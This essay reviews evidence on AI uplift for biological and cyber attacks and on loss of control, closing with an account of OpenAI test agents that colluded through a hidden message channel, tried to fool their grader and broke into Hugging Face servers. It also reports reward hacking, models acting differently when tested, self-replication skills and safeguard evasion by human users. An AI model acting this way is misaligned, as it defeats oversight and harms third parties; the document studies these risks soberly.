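The first trials of attack planning and similar written tasks found that models helped little. In 2024 RAND asked red-team cells, small groups playing attackers, to plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with biologists and students. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. The table compares them with some later trials. All the results except OpenAI's come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

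| Trial | Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 red-team cells | Attack plan | No significant uplift (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Written tasks | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
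| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | Trend in favour of the model, but too few people to tell |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 people | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control score with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |

None of these trials tested chemical weapons separately. The gap between good advice and successful execution presumably exists in chemistry too, but there is much less evidence about it, so it would be unwise to apply the biological figures to chemical weapons.

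The last trial in the table is the first with a large effect. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan, the treatment group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric (Future of Life Institute, 2025). With groups this small, two or three unusually able people could shift the ratio a lot. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it assessed.

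In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials of how much Claude Mythos Preview helps experts, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The results are in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. PhD-level biologists with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the other trial no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

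The failure counts compare users of one model with users of another, so they measure progress between models, not uplift over the web. The counts also don't fall with every newer model, since users of Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than users of the older Opus 4.5. The trial is still worrying in one respect, because experts can catch many of a model's errors, and a plan with four mistakes is closer to working than one with seven.

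The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a more recent trial, again with novices, that compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3. Participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus without knowing which model they were using, and assessors checked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Comparing Beam with a model people could already use is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial was small and had what Reflection calls a significant outlier, so it can't really establish that. At most, it shows that no difference stood out.

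### Working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to only the web. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well their developers protected them.

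The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training, and had to work out which supplies they needed. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The models may have helped more with individual tasks. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

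### What the laboratory trial rules out

The main result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The completion rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise have been.

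Hong and colleagues had expected higher completion rates. They planned for 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, they calculated that if models doubled the odds of success, an experiment like theirs would detect the effect only about 36% of the time, rising to 73% if models tripled the odds.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit is the same as in the main result, but the two intervals describe different things. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a result they had committed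 to in advance.

The pooled interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The team had planned for a ratio of about 2.1 and the forecasters expected about 2.3, so the trial does not refute the relative uplift that informed people expected. It does make a tripling on a typical task unlikely. It also gives good reason to reject the forecast of absolute success, because a 27% completion rate would have meant about 21 people in the model group completing the work, and only four did. In mid-2025, most novices failed at this work whatever tools they had.

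It is harder to say how far this applies to an actual weapons project. Participants already had a laboratory and supplies, the tasks were separate, and some were simpler than those in a real project. These conditions should make success more likely than it would be for an attacker. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. The interval also does not apply to later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

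### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that many claims about AI and biological weapons rested on speculation or weak study designs. They also argued that besides information, an attacker needs tacit skill, materials and equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

Some of what Hong and colleagues observed fits this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn from video. People in the model group lost confidence in the models' usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, and those who used the models most were no more likely than the others to succeed at growing cells.

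*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, gives a different explanation for many of the failures. It draws on the model group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the difficulty lay in the manual work. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). Many of the others failed because of a wrong choice that a better model might have corrected.

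We can't infer that all the others would have done equally well with better advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could plausibly find more uplift, but nobody has run one yet.

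*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others, goes further. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience to prevent misuse. The argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful evidence but does not measure what novices can do. SecureBio staff worked on this essay, the reanalysis, Zhang's study and ABC-Bench, so much of the case for high uplift comes from one organisation.

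These replies mostly concern skill. The sceptics' point about materials remains unanswered, because Hong's trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and a written plan for acquiring materials doesn't show that someone could obtain them.

The sceptics' case is also weaker for people who already know biology. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields might use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let experts test and revise far more designs, so agents may extend what the most capable people can do.

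There seems to be no published trial of AI uplift for trained biologists in a laboratory, partly because experts vary more than novices in what they already know. A new postdoctoral researcher and someone with twenty years in virology are both experts, but they would start from very different places. The lack of such trials is the most important gap in the evidence, since experts need the least help to become dangerous. Uplift trials do not measure how many experts would want to attack anyone.

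### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to make decisions before the science is settled. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the unofficial summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and the help a model could give to people who are already capable.

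Anthropic began applying stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. It judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* states that the company treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

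A determination that a model has probably crossed CB-1 is a judgement that the chance of a novice building a weapon with its help has become too high to ignore. No published laboratory trial comes close to showing that a novice has done this, and Hong's participants had trouble with much simpler work. The judgement seems reasonable for a company deciding on safeguards, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for somebody to succeed, but people should not cite it as an experimental result.

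The CB-2 threshold has also changed, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies. It used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, but to me it reads like a higher bar, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. A statement that a model has not crossed CB-2 therefore does not rule out substantial uplift for experts.

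Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. It says the company can't give the same assurance about its current models.

### Five cases from Anthropic's accounts

The same report gives some evidence of what people outside a trial try to do. Anthropic describes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons, and it withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries:

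- In May 2026 a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists from regions where Claude is not available. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's write-ups.
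- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be limited and mainly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
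- A researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was new medicines, but some of the molecules could also cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

These projects are all dual-use, meaning the same work could serve medicine or a weapon. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. On the published evidence, none of the five counts as weaponisation. Anthropic also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

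Outsiders cannot check any of this without the names. The report also supports a policy that suits Anthropic commercially, under which companies offer their strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. I would still give the cases some weight, because they show scientists with state connections going to considerable trouble to use American models for sensitive work, and getting anything from clerical help to a complete research proposal. By Anthropic's own account, the last two projects went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these projects were run by trained scientists working on new molecules.

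## Cyber attacks: what models can do and what attackers have done with them

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyber attack itself, so researchers can measure its attacking ability quite directly by giving it a network to break into and recording how far it gets. There is also much more evidence of real attackers using AI for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only a few skills in isolation,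 whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this lack of realism and complexity as a reason for building cyber ranges.

A cyber range is a simulated network that experts fill with machines, services and deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that each successful step makes the next one possible. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts inside the network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

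In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be luck. Results on Cooling Tower, a range focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. It was the first model to complete that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

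Models sometimes cheat in such tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that its staff read the transcripts to make sure cheating does not inflate published results. In late November 2026, AISI's blog still listed no range result for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, or for any later model.

### The missing defenders

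The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no security software to stop them, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Success on a range might therefore be weak evidence that a model could break into a bank or a power company.

AISI accepts the objection and says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges, but its ranges still lacked active defenders in July 2026. It has also used models to find several real configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform. That target is more realistic, but finding errors for the owner is easier than exploiting them while the owner tries to stop the attack.

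The objection has limited force for ordinary crime, because criminals can pick victims with poor security. It matters more for catastrophic attacks. An attacker who wants to shut down a national grid cannot switch to an easier target, and no published cyber range result shows how a model would perform against the grid's defenders.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

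AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months. The revision raises the implied annual growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

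We can be more confident that horizons are growing quickly than about the exact rate. AISI timed human experts on somewhat more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI cannot use them to find the limit of its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, so the horizons understate what models can do with more tokens.

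The estimate does not depend much on any single model. Leaving one out gives a pre-Mythos Preview doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. It warns that its curve is not a prediction, and the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical, at which the company thinks a model could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

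A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The Critical level refers to zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

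- It can find such flaws and develop working exploits, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model.

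The best evidence of what models can do comes from laboratory tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one test, Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research. They then realised that the copy of the browser used in the test lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra had the source code of a hardened operating system and could use up to 64 subagents. It went from an ordinary user account to full control of the system in less than 12 hours.

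Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, is less informative because OpenAI suspects that Astra had come across some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

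The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on current software and hardware to which it had added no deliberate flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

This is hard to reconcile with a rating that depends on success against hardened targets. The two companies may use the word differently, and they tested Astra under different conditions. But OpenAI's detailed account of its own tests covers one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" systems. The Critical rating is probably a cautious judgement based on impressive results against a few targets.

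Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, which presumably test whether a model can avoid detection by defenders, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 51%. Astra had a much larger lead at finding ways in.

OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admits the limits will block some legitimate defensive work. The safeguards are also meant to stop Astra from launching attacks nobody asked for, which would be a problem of control rather than weaponisation.

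### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used AI that operated with considerable autonomy. Google's threat report of May 2026 described a zero-day exploit developed with AI help. Both companies were reporting on their own investigations.

By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the operating model of the November campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It described five main cyber cases from the preceding months:

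| Group | What Claude did | What people did | Harm that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Automated much of the work, from preparing tools to sorting stolen data | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows | Stolen emails and drone technology, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Explored networks and extracted data, with little supervision in some cases | Set general goals and demanded payment | Theft from many companies, including millions of payment card records from one |
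| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Looked for software flaws around the clock and developed exploits | Designed the workflows and joined in the break-ins | Theft of students' personal data and of citizens' records |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested many targets in parallel | Set the scope for each target | Theft of an AI vendor's access keys, then attacks on about 30 AI companies |
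| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Helped to write tools, explore systems and extract data | Chose political targets and published the results | Access to at least 14 organisations, and a search tool that exposed people's political ties |

Almost all of this is Anthropic's own account. A Microsoft report from July 2026 supports part of the GTG-20006 case, describing a method that GTG-20006 used against hotel guests. Outsiders would find the rest hard to check because Anthropic does not name most of the victims. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how often people misuse Claude. It cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models.

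Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. That is plausible, since individual attackers handled dozens of victims in parallel and completed some breaches in two to three hours. These cases provide weaker support for its further claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". GTG-20006 appears to be a state intelligence operation, one of the GTG-10007 operators had been an intern at a security company, and the criminal behind GTG-50020 already had a history of break-ins. The hacktivist, who targeted 42 organisations alone, is a better example. But unlike the biology trials, these cases had no control group, so we cannot tell how much that person would have managed without Claude.

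According to Anthropic, the attacks mostly relied on familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and none depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly reduced the labour involved. More AI autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. All the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases do not show what a determined attacker could do with the best systems.

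### From useful to catastrophic

None of the five cases caused mass harm, so none counts as weaponisation. The victims lost data, money and privacy, which can be very serious for them but is far less than a catastrophe.

OpenAI plans its safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios: someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system, an attacker disrupts critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, or a major intrusion into international finance has multibillion-dollar consequences.

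To kill many people by attacking infrastructure, an attacker would have to break in, reach the systems that run physical equipment, and understand the particular site well enough to make it fail dangerously. The failure would also have to last even if operators disconnected the equipment or ran it by hand. The attacker would often need to hit more than one site, and what works at one may not work at the next. The attacker would also have to want mass harm, whereas extortionists need victims who can pay and spies usually prefer to go unnoticed.

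In the case that comes closest to physical infrastructure, which involves an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' home electric car chargers. Anthropic reports this as the attackers' claim and does not say they used this control. Cooling Tower gives some evidence that a model can complete an attack on a simulated industrial site, but the simulation had no defenders, real machinery or anyone to take over by hand.

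Attackers have come closer to a catastrophic scale in the number of organisations they can reach. In one case, an attacker got into a software company and took data from thousands of its customer organisations. GTG-10007 showed that it could both read and change a retailer's live systems. Attackers with that kind of access could do far more damage if they wanted to destroy things rather than sell data, so a change in their motives might increase the risk as much as a better model would.

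The criminal behind GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen in one intrusion, which is still far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of hundreds of billions of dollars. It would take 40,000 payments of $2.5 million to reach even $100 billion. A victim's losses can be much larger than the ransom demand, but probably not thousands of times larger.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reports another argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence that releasing such a model does not lead to disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers may need time to learn what a model can do, and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some of them. Those safeguards would not apply to an open-weight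 model of similar ability, and in July AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks.

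## Whether people could lose control of AI systems

Until 2026 the case that people could lose control of AI systems rested mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Gladstone's version, in which a misaligned AGI gains power and blocks its own shutdown, depends on four premises:

1. AI systems will be able to pursue long plans and act widely.
2. Training can leave those systems with ends that nobody intended.
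3. Systems with unintended ends would sometimes evade correction.
4. People might then fail to recover control.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance would give the whole argument about 41%. If they instead gave the fourth premise, that people would fail to recover control, a 10% chance, the total would drop to about 5%. These figures are only illustrative, but the conclusion clearly depends a lot on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it.

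The argument covers only active loss of control. Passive loss would require neither the second premise nor the third.

### Long plans and wide reach

AI agents already work for days on a single task. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for such work and saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole runs, and then restored limited access.

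Even if a model rarely does anything wrong, the risk adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a seriously unwanted action at each step. Over 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. This treats the steps as independent, which is optimistic, since an agent that is stuck probably becomes more likely to try something drastic.

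An AI system that can work for a long time doesn't necessarily have wide reach, though. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is different from power. They say AI systems gain power mainly as organisations adopt them and give them permissions, which happens slowly in high-stakes fields. That seems right for power stations and armies, but it is less convincing for computer networks, because an agent that can break in doesn't need permission. The first premise is therefore well supported for work on computers and mostly a forecast for everything else.

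### Ends that nobody intended

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and if the score is high, training makes the model's behaviour more likely. If the model gets a high score in a way the developer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that behaviour too.

After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found new examples of training rewarding agents for getting around restrictions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it, and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which its tools did not allow, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Training rewarded that as well. OpenAI found that this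 kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

So training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. It is less clear that it produces the goals the argument depends on, which a system would pursue across many different situations. A shortcut could just be a habit that a system falls into when a task is broken. One of OpenAI's findings favours this explanation. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A system with a settled goal of its own would presumably not drop it because of extra instructions. It might hide the goal if it took the instructions as a sign of closer supervision, but that explanation would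 need separate evidence.

In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental risk argue that the concept of misalignment is incoherent. They point out that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it hacks a website to solve a problem it was supposed to solve honestly. Their complaint about loose usage is fair, but the second premise needs only the narrower sense. OpenAI told its agents to use one specified method, and they used others. We can tell without a theory of human values that OpenAI did not want this.

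### Instrumental convergence

Gladstone reasons that gaining power and staying switched on help with most goals. This applies instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it a few years later. A system could seek power and resist being switched off without fearing death or valuing power for its own sake.

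Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Gladstone cites. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the system between states with known probabilities, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

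Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. If its goal depends only on the final state, and we know nothing about which state that goal ranks highest, each of the ten is equally likely to be ranked highest. Accepting shutdown is then optimal for only one goal in ten, or one in n + 1 if staying on lets the system reach n other final states.

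The theorem is more general. It applies to any reward function and all the ways of reshuffling its rewards among states. If the options left after one action include a relabelled copy of all the options left after another, the first action is better in at least as many of the reshuffled versions as it is worse. Staying on usually leaves more options open than being off, so for most goals, counted this way, an optimal system avoids shutdown.

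The theorem's main limitation is that it describes most possible goals but does not account for how likely each one is. Developers choose reward functions deliberately, to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, so goals compatible with shutdown could be a tiny share of the mathematical possibilities and still be what training usually produces.

The theorem also assumes a system that finds the best policy in a finite world it fully observes, which no language model does. This is probably a less serious problem, since Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many decision-makers that are not optimal. Finally, "power" here means having many options, which does not by itself imply deceiving people or overpowering them. The theorem gives a good reason to worry about a system whose goals are already far from what its developers wanted, but no estimate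 of how likely such a system is.

### Behaving differently under test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether AI models act covertly, and whether they do so less when they recognise a test. They also trained models to reason about rules against covert action. This training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model across their tests from 13% to 0.4%.

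Remarks in the models' written reasoning also showed that they recognised the test. In one experimental run, this measure of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduces covert behaviour. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models recognising the test, so a developer can't be sure that a low rate of covert behaviour in tests would hold in ordinary use.

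A remark about being tested is not itself an attempt to evade anything, and how often a model makes one depends on how much of its reasoning it writes down. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticise research on AI scheming more broadly. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into what they saw. They think scheming studies often lack proper control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. This is a good reason to distrust a single alarming transcript, but it applies less to the o3 result, which compares rates before and after training.

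### Recovering control

The fourth premise requires a system to stay out of reach after people notice the problem and try to stop it. It could do this by, for example, copying itself to computers that its developer does not control. AISI tests models on skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and getting a copy running on a new machine. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

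Success rates on individual skills overstate a model's chance of escaping. If an escape took four skills and a model managed each 60% of the time, independently, it would manage all four only about 13% of the time. The tests also use simplified settings. In AISI's earlier work, models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. A stolen copy of a frontier model would also need a lot of specialised hardware, and the hardware's owner might notice.

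Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without having to give them the right goals. People can limit what a system may do, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other dangerous technology. They also expect poorly controlled systems to fail in minor roles before anyone trusts them with important ones. This is the strongest argument against the fourth premise, but it relies on the limits working and on people noticing when they fail.

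### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a long account of the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment except free use of its models for the analysis.

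The incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. To measure the models' full ability, it disabled many of the safeguards that customers' models have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. Almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

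Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had meant them to be. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July, agents found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, vetoed some of each other's plans, and passed on notes before their budgets ran out. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that could help only the others.

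Wijk and colleagues think the agents sought data held by Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. They consider stealing the answers a lesser motive, although the press mostly reported it as the aim and OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the string.

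An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 were interested in the grader. It classified this interest as the primary motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, and they could have passed with the strings they already had.

The difference in motive matters for the third premise because an agent that steals answers is cheating on a task, while one that tries to fool the grader is trying to defeat a form of oversight, even if the overseer is only a program.

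On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed on the internet. The agents broke in the next day. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied private data, including four code repositories.

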